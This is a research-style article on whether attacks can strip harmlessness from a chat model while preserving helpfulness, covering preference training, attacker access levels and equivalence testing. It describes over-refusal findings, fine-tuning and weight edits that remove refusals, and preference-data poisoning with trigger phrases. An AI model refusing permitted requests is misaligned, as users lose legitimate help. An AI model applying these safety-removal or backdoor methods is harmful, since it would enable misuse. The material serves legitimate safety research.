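# Removing one aligned value from a language model while keeping the others: harmlessness and helpfulness

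## How a model is trained to be helpful and harmless, and where an attacker can interfere

A chat model is a large language model that answers requests in conversation. Developers train such models to be both helpful and harmless. Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user asked. Harmlessness is the disposition not to produce content or assistance that causes harm, and its most visible form is refusal, when the model declines a request. The same training process produces both properties, and both are stored in the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model outputs. An attacker may want to remove one property, usually harmlessness, and keep the other. Whether that can work depends on how the model acquired the two properties and which parts of the process the attacker can reach.

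### From a pretrained model to a chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next token. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and the intermediate versions as well as the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days and all later training took about nine.

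Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this is probably because web text contains few instructions paired with answers. They add that base models reproduce the toxicity and profanity of their training text.

Supervised fine-tuning is the next step. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give each response a high probability after its prompt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million such examples, covering coding, science, tool use and other areas. About 11,000 of them come from CoCoNot, a dataset in the safety category.

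The next stage is preference training. It uses preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. Developers can train a separate reward model on these pairs to give any response a single score, then use reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards higher-scoring responses. Alternatively, they can train the chat model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known direct method. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the starting model, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly.

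In the early work people supplied the labels, but other models now do much of this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, the developers simply took a large model's answer as the better one and a very small model's answer as the worse one. A last stage of reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. *WildTrace* (2026) describes this combination of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning as typical of current practice. Companies usually repeat the process, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in production they keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models.

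The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gained nearly all of its harmlessness from supervised fine-tuning and lost a little of it in later stages. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the share of unsafe answers at each published stage of the model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the share fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It rose again with preference training and was 3.9% in the finished model. On a second set, AILuminate, it was 35.4% in the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% in the finished model. The SORRY-Bench difference between 3.0% and 3.9% is too small to be reliable, since the test used one response per prompt and another language model as judge.

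The same study covers versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without the supervised stage. The version trained on a general mix of chat tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, a higher share than the base model. Latif and colleagues warn that the versions differ in both data and objectives, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause. One simple explanation that fits the result is that a base model may fail at many harmful requests because it handles requests poorly in general. Training it to respond better, without safety examples, would then also improve its answers to harmful requests.

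### What preference training does to the probabilities

The usual objective of preference training fits in one line. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model (normally the product of supervised fine-tuning) and $\pi$ for the model in training. The developer looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

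The first term is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model and is zero when they have not moved. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the second term, the best solution would be useless because the model would put all its probability on whichever response scores highest (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*).

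With the second term in place, the best solution has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. For a given prompt, the objective can be rewritten as a constant, $\beta\log Z(x)$, minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions agree, so the maximum lies at $\pi=\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

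For example, suppose the starting model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time and otherwise complies, and the reward for refusing is 4 points higher than the reward for complying. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by $e^4$, about 55, so the trained model refuses about 86% of the time. It refuses 45% of the time with $\beta=2$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta=0.5$.

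Under this formula, the trained model can still produce any response the starting model could, even if only rarely, because the exponential of a finite reward is always above zero. Ordinary preference training has no hard rule like the one Korbak and colleagues describe for curse words, which sets the probability of every offending text to zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

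The formula also shows what clean removal would mean. Suppose the reward were a plain sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the trained model would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{helpful}}/\beta\big)\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{harmless}}/\beta\big).$$

In theory, dividing out the last factor leaves exactly the model that helpfulness training alone would have produced from the same start. In practice, rewards need not be sums, and nobody can directly divide a network by a factor. Some of the harmlessness may also already be in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as most of it was in Olmo 3.

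### "Helpful, honest, harmless"

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) to call an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words for being simple and memorable, and explained them only briefly. A helpful system clearly attempts the task, does so concisely, and asks for more information when it needs it. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses as much uncertainty as is warranted. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. The researchers acknowledged that the criteria conflict, most plainly when a user wants help with something that would hurt others.

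The first large use of the terms in preference training came a few months later, from the same company. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly left honesty aside and collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text task and picked the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which then served as the example to avoid. The core dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

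The two sets of judgements conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, although a model trained on both could handle both. Bai and colleagues found that chat models trained only for helpfulness were "far easier to red-team", that is, to provoke into harmful responses. *Constitutional AI* (2022) also used helpful-only models, as the starting point for training harmless ones. Developers have therefore deliberately built what an attacker wants, a capable assistant without harmlessness training, but they did not make it by removing harmlessness from a finished helpful and harmless model.

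The 2022 work also shows why the reweighting formula shouldn't be taken too literally. Bai and colleagues set the weight on the divergence to 0.001 and thought they might not have needed it at all. At that value, a one-point reward gap multiplies the odds by $e^{1000}$, and the ideal solution is close to the collapse that the divergence term is there to prevent. Their models were nowhere near it, because training ended long before. The formula therefore gives the direction in which training pushes a model, but a real model stops before it reaches the ideal solution. Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence. They conjectured that this kind of training may mostly concentrate a model on part of what it could already do, without teaching it new skills.

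### Four kinds of access

The weakest attacker can only supply text to the model. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only their own messages and cannot alter the model's earlier replies or the markers that separate the speakers. This attacker may be the user, or a third party who plants text in, for example, an email that an honest user's assistant later processes. In both cases the weights stay the same. In terms of the formula, the attacker chooses $x$ but cannot change $\pi^*$, so the effect is limited to that conversation and does not reach other users.

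Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without handing it over. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe this arrangement in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. The customer uploads example conversations, the vendor runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can use the result but never sees the weights. On the OpenAI service they tested in 2023, the only setting customers could change was the number of passes over the data. An attacker using such a service can change the weights only through the choice of examples, and the vendor can inspect those examples and test the resulting model. Qi and colleagues found that harmful examples removed most of the refusals in the models of the time. Ordinary, well-meant data also weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent, so inspecting the examples is only a partial safeguard.

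A person who holds the weights faces none of these checks. They can train the model further on any data and by any method, edit the weights directly, or interfere with the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to each token) while it runs. They can run it without the filters a company would have put around it, and no one can recall their copy. With a fully open release such as Olmo 3, they also have the base model and every stage in between, so instead of removing harmlessness from the finished model, they can go back to an earlier stage and train again. That takes more computing than a small edit and requires someone who can run the training well.

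An attacker can interfere before the model is finished by slipping altered pairs into the preference data. The developer then trains on those pairs, which changes $r$ in the formula. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can alter only a small share of the pairs. They consider this realistic because the owner of a model usually does not know the full history of its preference data. One of their attacks aims to lower a single alignment property when a set phrase, called a trigger, appears in the prompt, and to leave the model normal otherwise.

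About 20 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the 2022 dataset that Bai and colleagues gathered. A reversed label could go unnoticed in that data because the company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. When models generate the pairs, as they now do for much of Olmo 3, a dishonest annotator has fewer chances to interfere, and attackers would presumably turn to the public datasets and outside models that developers use.

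A model that complies with every request but has become muddled or ignorant is of little use for difficult tasks, including harmful ones. If the model still works as well as before, it is much more useful to someone who wants to misuse it, and therefore more dangerous. The question is whether an attacker with any of these kinds of access can remove harmlessness from a finished model and keep its helpfulness intact, or whether the attack damages helpfulness too.

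## What separates harmlessness from helpfulness

Whether an attack can remove harmlessness without removing helpfulness depends on what the two words mean, and developers have not always used them the same way. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers interpret the words intuitively. That was enough for collecting data, but claiming that a model lost one property and kept the other requires more precise definitions.

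### Two definitions and five cases

To keep the two properties separate, a judge of helpfulness should consider only how well the response does what the user asked, and ignore whether the model should have complied. Helpfulness in this sense is primarily a property of single responses, and a model is helpful to the extent that its responses are. Harmlessness is a disposition of the model to act in certain ways across many requests, including ones nobody has sent yet, so a single response can only be evidence of it.

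| Case | Helpfulness | Harm done | Evidence about harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer to an ordinary question | High | None | Almost none |
| A refusal of a dangerous request | Low | None | In favour |
| A refusal of a harmless request that sounds dangerous | Low | None | Almost none |
| A competent answer to a dangerous request | High | Possibly serious | Against |
| An incompetent answer to a dangerous request | Low | Little or none | Against |

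We learn almost nothing about a model's harmlessness from a good answer to an ordinary question, because a model with no safety training could have given the same answer. We also learn almost nothing about it when a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. This is over-refusal, which means declining an acceptable request, and it deprives the user of a useful answer without making anyone safer.

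Helpfulness is defined narrowly on purpose, so a competent answer to a dangerous request counts as helpful. If an answer counted as less helpful because the request was dangerous, removing harmlessness would lower helpfulness by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The incompetent answer is the hardest case. Suppose a user asks for instructions for a weapon and the model willingly writes a page of nonsense. The page hurts nobody, but the model did not hold back, and a more capable model with the same disposition would have given working instructions. The response is harmless in effect, while the model that wrote it is not harmless in disposition. For requests of this kind, the difference can be written as

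$$P(\text{harmful help}) = P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt}).$$

Harmlessness concerns the first factor, how often a model attempts dangerous requests, and ability concerns the second, how often its attempts succeed. For example, one model might attempt 90% of dangerous requests and succeed in 5% of its attempts, while another attempts 5% and succeeds in 90%. Both give harmful help 4.5% of the time. If further training raises the success rate of both to 95%, the first gives harmful help 85.5% of the time and the second 4.75%. A test that only counts harmful outputs would have given them equal scores before that training. The formula doesn't cover insults or slurs, which take no skill and cause harm as soon as someone reads them.

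### Refusal, harmlessness and inability

Harmless models often refuse, but a model can also refuse because it lacks the knowledge or tools for a task. A model can avoid harm without refusing, for example by answering only the safe part of a question.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, producing 3,200 prompt-response pairs. They first recorded whether each response carried out the request, because a model may say it refuses and then do the task anyway. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%, and they returned a message that did not comply in 77%. In the remaining 2%, a safety filter blocked the request, leaving no response to judge. Such a filter makes a company's service safer without changing the model's disposition.

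The researchers then looked at the reasons stated in the non-compliant responses. About 70% cited ethics or the law, 23% gave no real reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, and 1% said the model was unable to help. The stated reason may not be the true cause. A model may be able to do a task that its response says it can't, and it may attempt a task beyond its ability without any warning. Non-compliance includes not only refusals but also responses that answer a different, harmless question without saying so. Another language model, GPT-5.5, labelled the responses. On a sample of 100, it matched the human verdict on compliance 95 times.

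An attack that stops a model from refusing does not necessarily make it harmful, because the model may evade the request in some other way, or try to comply and fail. Some studies of models' internals have also found partly separate signals for harm and for refusal, so an edit might affect one more than the other.

### How annotators have labelled a competent harmful answer

Developers turn these ideas into training data by asking people to compare responses. How they word the question determines what a model learns about answers that are competent but harmful.

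When a user asks for something dangerous, the response that follows the request most closely tends to be the harmful one. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgements in separate conversations, so each pair of responses has only one label. Dangerous requests usually came up in the conversations where workers were trying to provoke harm. If a model answered one competently, the worker marked that answer as the more harmful response, and nobody recorded that it was also the one that did what the user asked. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data therefore has to extrapolate to such answers. It apparently favours them, which would explain why reward models trained mainly on one kind of judgement did so badly on the other.

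In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge the same pairs of responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked the two responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response follows the instruction fully and is well organized, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first should rank higher for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness, so a competent harmful answer can be explicitly labeled as the more helpful one in this data.

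The team trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings. On the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels they trained a second model, which they call a cost model, $C$. Its score is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. They then looked for the chat model that solves

$$\text{maximise}\;\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0,$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. Under this rule, a gain in helpfulness cannot make up for a breach of the limit. The limit applies only to the average, however, so some harmful answers can pass if the others are safe enough.

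In practice, the training rewards $R-\lambda C$. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is too high and falls when the model is comfortably within the limit. If $\lambda$ stayed fixed, this would be a plain sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, for which clean removal is possible in theory. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one property at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still gave smaller improvements than the adjustable weight.

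Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports separate human evaluations of the two properties. A competent harmful answer can score high for helpfulness and low for safety, and what the chat model learns from it depends on how the developer combines the scores. Dai and colleagues count Llama 2 among the methods in which developers set that balance by hand, which they say makes adapting a model to a new use slow.

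Reports of "unchanged helpfulness" after an attack can therefore mean different things. When a model starts to comply with dangerous requests, a score based on *Safe RLHF*'s labels should go up, while a score from a reward model trained on mixed judgements might go down. Even a reward model meant to measure one value can partly measure the other.

### The case that the values are separable

People can judge harmlessness and helpfulness separately, and they agree with each other somewhat more when they do. In the *Safe RLHF* study, annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. The researchers also approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the combined ones. This suggests that much of the disagreement over a single label comes from people weighing the two properties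 differently.

However, Dai and colleagues found in early discussions that workers could have trouble with preference dimensions that had been "artificially decoupled", and wrote two guides to explain them. They also tested about 200 candidate annotators and kept 70. Their figures show that trained people can separate the two properties, but not that users ordinarily do.

The two properties can also improve together in training. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model, for three rounds and reduced its harmful responses from 53.1% to 2.5% of their evaluation prompts. Human raters also preferred the new model's helpfulness by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of direct comparisons. But Alpaca had a lot of room to improve because it started out weak in both respects, and a strong model might have to give up more of one property to gain in the other. *PKU-SafeRLHF*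 (2024), which describes a later dataset with the same two kinds of label, also reports improvements in both properties for a model trained with separate preferences.

Helpful-only models, like those *Constitutional AI* started from, are more direct evidence. They show that a model can learn to follow instructions well without learning to be harmless. They don't show that someone can remove harmlessness from a model that learned both, because that model may use the same internal mechanisms for the two.

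Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, come closer to this problem. They found the change in a model's weights that went with each value, then added both changes to a common starting model, scaling each by an adjustable number. Raising or lowering these numbers shifted the model's behaviour smoothly. This suggests that the two values are at least partly separate in the weights, because otherwise adding separately learned changes should have made the model's behaviour unpredictable.

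Even so, a trade-off between the values remained. With both strengths set to 1, their version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored higher for helpfulness than the same model trained with *Safe RLHF*'s method (2.00 against 1.58) but lower for harmlessness (3.25 against 5.44). The scores come from the *Safe RLHF* project's reward and cost models and have no natural unit, so a point of helpfulness can't be compared with a point of harmlessness. The researchers also built the combination from parts they had kept separate from the start, whereas an attacker has a finished model and does not know which part of each weight belongs to which value.

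### The case that they are not

The main objection is that a person's request may be a poor guide to what would help them. Someone in a crisis may ask a chat model for a way to end their life. A complete and accurate answer would fulfill the request but could lead to their death. If helpfulness includes serving the user's real interests, that answer is not helpful, and a model guided by either value would respond the same way in this case.

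This argument is strongest when the user is the likely victim. It is much weaker when the user wants to defraud strangers, because a competent answer may serve that user's interests well. Claiming that crime is bad for the criminal too would make helpfulness depend on a theory of what is good for people, and annotators would have to apply that theory to every pair of responses.

Refusals can also support the objection, since a good refusal can be useful. Some of Bai and colleagues' early models gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. They concluded that the models had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. A model can score very well on dangerous prompts by learning to recognize and refuse them, which is easier than learning to be helpful.

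They would have preferred a model that acts as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. Their data could not teach this well, because workers who were trying to provoke harmful replies always picked the worse response. The models learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a really good reply to a harmful request. To partly fix this, the team trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

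OpenAI has since made this idea part of its training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalizes unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and gives credit for direct and indirect helpfulness. A model can be indirectly helpful by steering the user towards something safe that meets the underlying need. The method is aimed especially at dual-use questions, whose answers have both legitimate and dangerous uses and where the user's intent is hard to know. The model may then give general information but leave out details that someone could act on. OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained this way, with its earlier model o3, and reports better safety on dual-use prompts, less severe failures and substantially more helpfulness. These are the company's own results. The two models also differ in other ways, so OpenAI's controlled experiments, which also favoured the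 new method, are better evidence for it.

Many models now do more than refuse. Li and colleagues found that 55% of non-compliant responses offered an alternative or a change of topic, and about 39% also gave some safer help. The 39% is approximate because the automatic judge agreed less well with people on this feature, and it includes poor alternatives as well as good ones. Li and colleagues are also concerned that a refusal could itself do harm. When the request concerned suicide or self-harm, around 40% of refusals described what the user wanted as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. The researchers did not test how users reacted, so this harm is plausible but unconfirmed.

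Harmlessness is harder to judge when one refusal can be better than another. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test in which reward models must sometimes pick the better of two harmless responses. People agreed with its harmlessness labels 78.0% of the time, compared with 89.1% for Reward Bench, an older test that only separates refusals from harmful answers. Agreement was higher for Reward Bench partly because it left out the difficult comparisons.

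A model's choice to refuse may still be able to change separately from the quality of its refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive by adjusting the model while it runs, without moving the boundary between accepted and refused requests. An attacker could in principle move that boundary with little effect on how the model treats everyone else.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to define helpfulness, and the definition matters mainly for dangerous requests. If an attack turns a safe completion into full compliance, helpfulness rises under *Safe RLHF*'s narrow definition but may fall under one that includes the user's interests. The two definitions nearly always give the same result for ordinary requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet or summarizing a report, so those requests are a better place to look for lost helpfulness. The narrow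 definition is more useful for studying attacks because it leaves open whether removing harmlessness also reduces helpfulness, but that does not mean developers should train their models on it.

### Honesty as a third value

Honesty, the third criterion that Askell and colleagues proposed, overlaps with both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest response, so their helpfulness labels already reflect some honesty, but not enough to rely on. The workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The resulting reward models also scored a fluent but inaccurate account of American presidential elections much higher than a plain admission of ignorance.

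Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, trained models for honesty alone. They define an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits when it does not know. This differs from truthfulness, which requires a statement to match the world, whether or not the model has learned the fact. The researchers could not directly observe what a model knows, so they estimated it by asking each training question ten times and calculating the share of correct answers.

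They then fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 trivia questions. One version was trained to put a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident" before its answers to questions it could answer and to decline those it could not. On new questions from the same source, the original model never declined. The trained model declined 58.9% of the questions that neither model answered correctly. It also declined 10.7% of the questions that the original had answered correctly, a form of over-refusal unrelated to danger. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 73.7% to 73.3%.

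Honesty training hardly changed the model's helpfulness or harmlessness. On 1,320 tasks such as summarizing, coding and writing, GPT-4 rated the original model's helpfulness at 8.62 out of 10 and the trained model's at 8.61. To measure harmlessness, GPT-4o rated the models' responses to 700 prompts that could provoke harmful ones. It rated 666 of the original model's responses safe, 34 controversial and none unsafe. After honesty training, the counts were 662, 38 and zero. After a second version of the training, which made the model more cautious about trivia, they were 669, 31 and zero.

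The model learned to decline many more questions without becoming noticeably more or less harmless, which fits the view that refusal and harmlessness are different. The test had little room to show an improvement because the original model gave no unsafe responses. It could have shown a decline in harmlessness and did not, but it used only direct prompts that made no attempt to get around the model's training.

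It is less clear why harmlessness held up. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, well-meant data could weaken refusals, and 8,000 trivia questions seem to be data of that kind. But the honesty data also contained many polite refusals, which may have helped preserve the model's habit of declining. Yang and colleagues had a suitable control, a model fine-tuned on the same questions with the correct answer in place of every "I don't know", but they did not report its harmlessness. Their result shows that a developer can add one value and leave the others nearly unchanged. An attacker who wants to remove one faces a different task, because the training that made the model harmless may also have shaped how it helps.

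## When a break counts as selective

When Yang and colleagues trained a model for honesty, its helpfulness rating moved from 8.62 to 8.61 out of 10, and hardly anyone would call that a change. If the rating had fallen to 8.4, people could reasonably disagree about whether helpfulness had changed, and a researcher who had already seen the result could pick whichever standard suited their conclusion. Researchers who want to claim that an attack broke one value and left the others intact therefore need to decide how large a drop counts as a change before they measure it.

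### Two requirements

A break is selective when it meets two requirements. The target value, which is the property the attacker wants to remove, must fall by at least an amount the researcher has stated. Every other property the researcher measures must stay within a margin chosen beforehand. Write $\Delta T$ for the change in the target value's score and $\Delta Q_1,\dots,\Delta Q_k$ for the changes in $k$ other properties, such as honesty, knowledge and helpfulness on ordinary requests. With a required loss $d$ and margins $m_1,\dots,m_k$, the break is selective if

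$$\Delta T\le -d\quad\text{and}\quad |\Delta Q_j|<m_j\ \text{ for every } j.$$

An attack that lowers refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 90% and changes nothing else would normally fail the first requirement. An attack that removes every refusal but also lowers the model's mathematics score by a fifth fails the second. A claim of selectivity also covers only the properties tested, so a researcher who tested knowledge and arithmetic can't conclude that honesty survived.

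The choice of measure also affects how much of the target value appears to be lost. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared ways of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing. He counted the remaining refusals both by searching for stock phrases and with an automatic judge, and for a given model the two counts differed by 7 percentage points on average. An edit could therefore meet a required loss of 5 points under one method and miss it under the other. A model that refuses less also doesn't necessarily give more harmful help. Young cites an earlier experiment in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

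Margins need to apply to the properties themselves, not to a substitute. Young accepted only edits that changed the model's probabilities for the first token of its response by less than a fixed amount. This limit was set in advance, as the definition requires, but it did not bound the loss of capability, because a model can start its answer as before and go wrong later.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

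Suppose a model answers 2,000 test questions before and after an attack. After the attack, it gets 100 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 80 right that it used to get wrong, so its accuracy falls by one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.3. The change is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a loss of two points, so the result does not show that the attack left the model's ability intact.

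This mistake is common. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all based that conclusion on a non-significant result. The mistake also makes it easier to find "no difference" by testing less, because fewer questions give a wider interval. With 200 questions and the same rates of change, the interval would be about three times as wide.

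An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher assumes that the change is at least as large as the margin, $m$, and looks for evidence against this. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against a loss of $m$ or more and the other against a gain of $m$ or more. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the change is smaller than $m$ in either direction. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

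With a margin of two points, the model in the example fails because its 90% interval runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.1. The data show neither damage nor preservation. If the test had 8,000 questions and the same rates of change, the 95% interval would run from a loss of 1.7 points to a loss of 0.3, a significant difference. The 90% interval would run from a loss of 1.6 points to a loss of 0.4, inside the margin. The larger test would show that the attack did some damage, but too little to matter by the standard set beforehand.

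*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, reports results like this. It compares language models' accuracy in the two languages, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed the equivalence test. Four of them also showed a statistically significant difference between the languages, of at most 4.8 points, a result the paper calls "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

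How many questions a test needs depends on how many answers change. Let $p_d$ be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. If the attack has no true effect on accuracy, the number of questions that gives an 80% chance of passing is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,p_d}{m^2}.$$

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured $p_d$ for compressed models, which are copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory. Their makers often claim that they work as well as the originals, which is much like claiming that an attack preserved a model's ability. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the typical $p_d$ was 0.14. At that value, the formula requires about 3,000 questions for a margin of two points and about 12,000 for a margin of one point. Singh's own figure for two points is 2,164, because his formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282.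 That gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of passing, but only about a 60% chance that both pass, as they must. The formula in Lakens's primer accounts for this. An attack may also change more or fewer of a model's answers than compression does, so researchers would have to measure $p_d$ for the attack itself.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had a margin stated in advance. In public test records, he compared 1,707 pairs of scores and found 145 that were exactly equal. In 128 of these, the two models had got different questions right. The same thing could easily happen after an attack. A model that stops refusing medical questions might gain points on them and lose as many in mathematics, leaving its total score unchanged. Reporting how many answers changed in each direction would reveal this.

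The scoring program can also distort measurements of a model's ability. Singh scored the same responses from one model to a set of mathematics problems, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer, and the measured accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6%. An attack that only changes how a model formats its answers could therefore look like a large loss of ability.

### Choosing the margins

Statistics alone can't determine how wide a margin should be. Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to choose the smallest difference that would matter for the decision, and to justify the choice openly. In drug testing, a new version of a medicine counts as equivalent if the 90% interval for its ratio to the old one falls between 0.80 and 1.25. For an attack on a model, a sensible margin might be the smallest loss that would make the model noticeably less useful to someone who wants to misuse it.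 *NOLLI*'s 10-point margin matches the tolerance of its difficulty bands, but it would be far too wide here.

When theory and practice offer no guidance, Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably detect. That is a reasonable start in psychology, where theories seldom predict exact effect sizes, but it is a poor rule for attacks because a small sample would produce a wide margin, and the attack would pass as selective.

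Lakens also describes a one-sided version, which only rules out a change in one direction. It would be enough for checking only whether an attacked model has lost ability. Showing that a break is selective requires the two-sided version, because a model that has become more flattering or more willing to guess has changed, even if some score went up.

Since every property must stay inside its margin, each extra property makes a selective break harder to demonstrate. If an attack has no side effects and each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of confirming this, all ten will do so only about 11% of the time. To reach 80% overall, each test needs about a 98% chance, which requires many more questions. A study that reports one or two small losses among many properties has not shown a selective break, though the study may just have been too small to show one.

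### Stealth, locality and preserved capability

Papers use several words for the claim that an attack leaves a model otherwise normal, and the words describe different comparisons.

| Claim | When researchers test the model | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Trigger absent | All behaviour, including the target value |
| Locality | Attack active | Every property except the target value |
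| Preserved capability | Attack active | Scores on tests with known right answers |

Stealth applies only to attacks that someone can switch on, for example with a trigger phrase. The model behaves normally until the phrase appears, which makes the attack hard to discover. If the phrase then makes the model write nonsense, the attack is stealthy but not selective. An edit that permanently removes harmlessness and changes nothing else is selective but not stealthy, because anyone who sends the model a harmful request will notice. The second requirement for a selective break is therefore locality rather than stealth.

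Fu and colleagues separate the two ideas in a footnote, but their main scores measure only the property under attack. Attack success is the drop in that property's reward when the trigger is present, and stealthiness is one minus the absolute change in the same reward when the trigger is absent. High scores on both therefore can't establish that a break is selective, because the other properties may also have changed. In the main part of the paper, they test locality only for a different attack, which makes a model mention a chosen brand, politician or political topic. The side effects of that attack could be severe. In one case, the share of helpfulness comparisons the model won fell from 58% to 26%.

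An attack can preserve a model's capabilities without being local. The model can answer as many multiple-choice questions correctly as before and still have become less honest, ruder or worse at following instructions. Most requests to a chat model, such as for advice or a draft of a letter, have no single right answer, so a test with known answers may miss a decline in how well the model handles them. Studies that report only such tests have not shown that the attack preserved helpfulness.

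### Why harmful and ordinary prompts need separate scores

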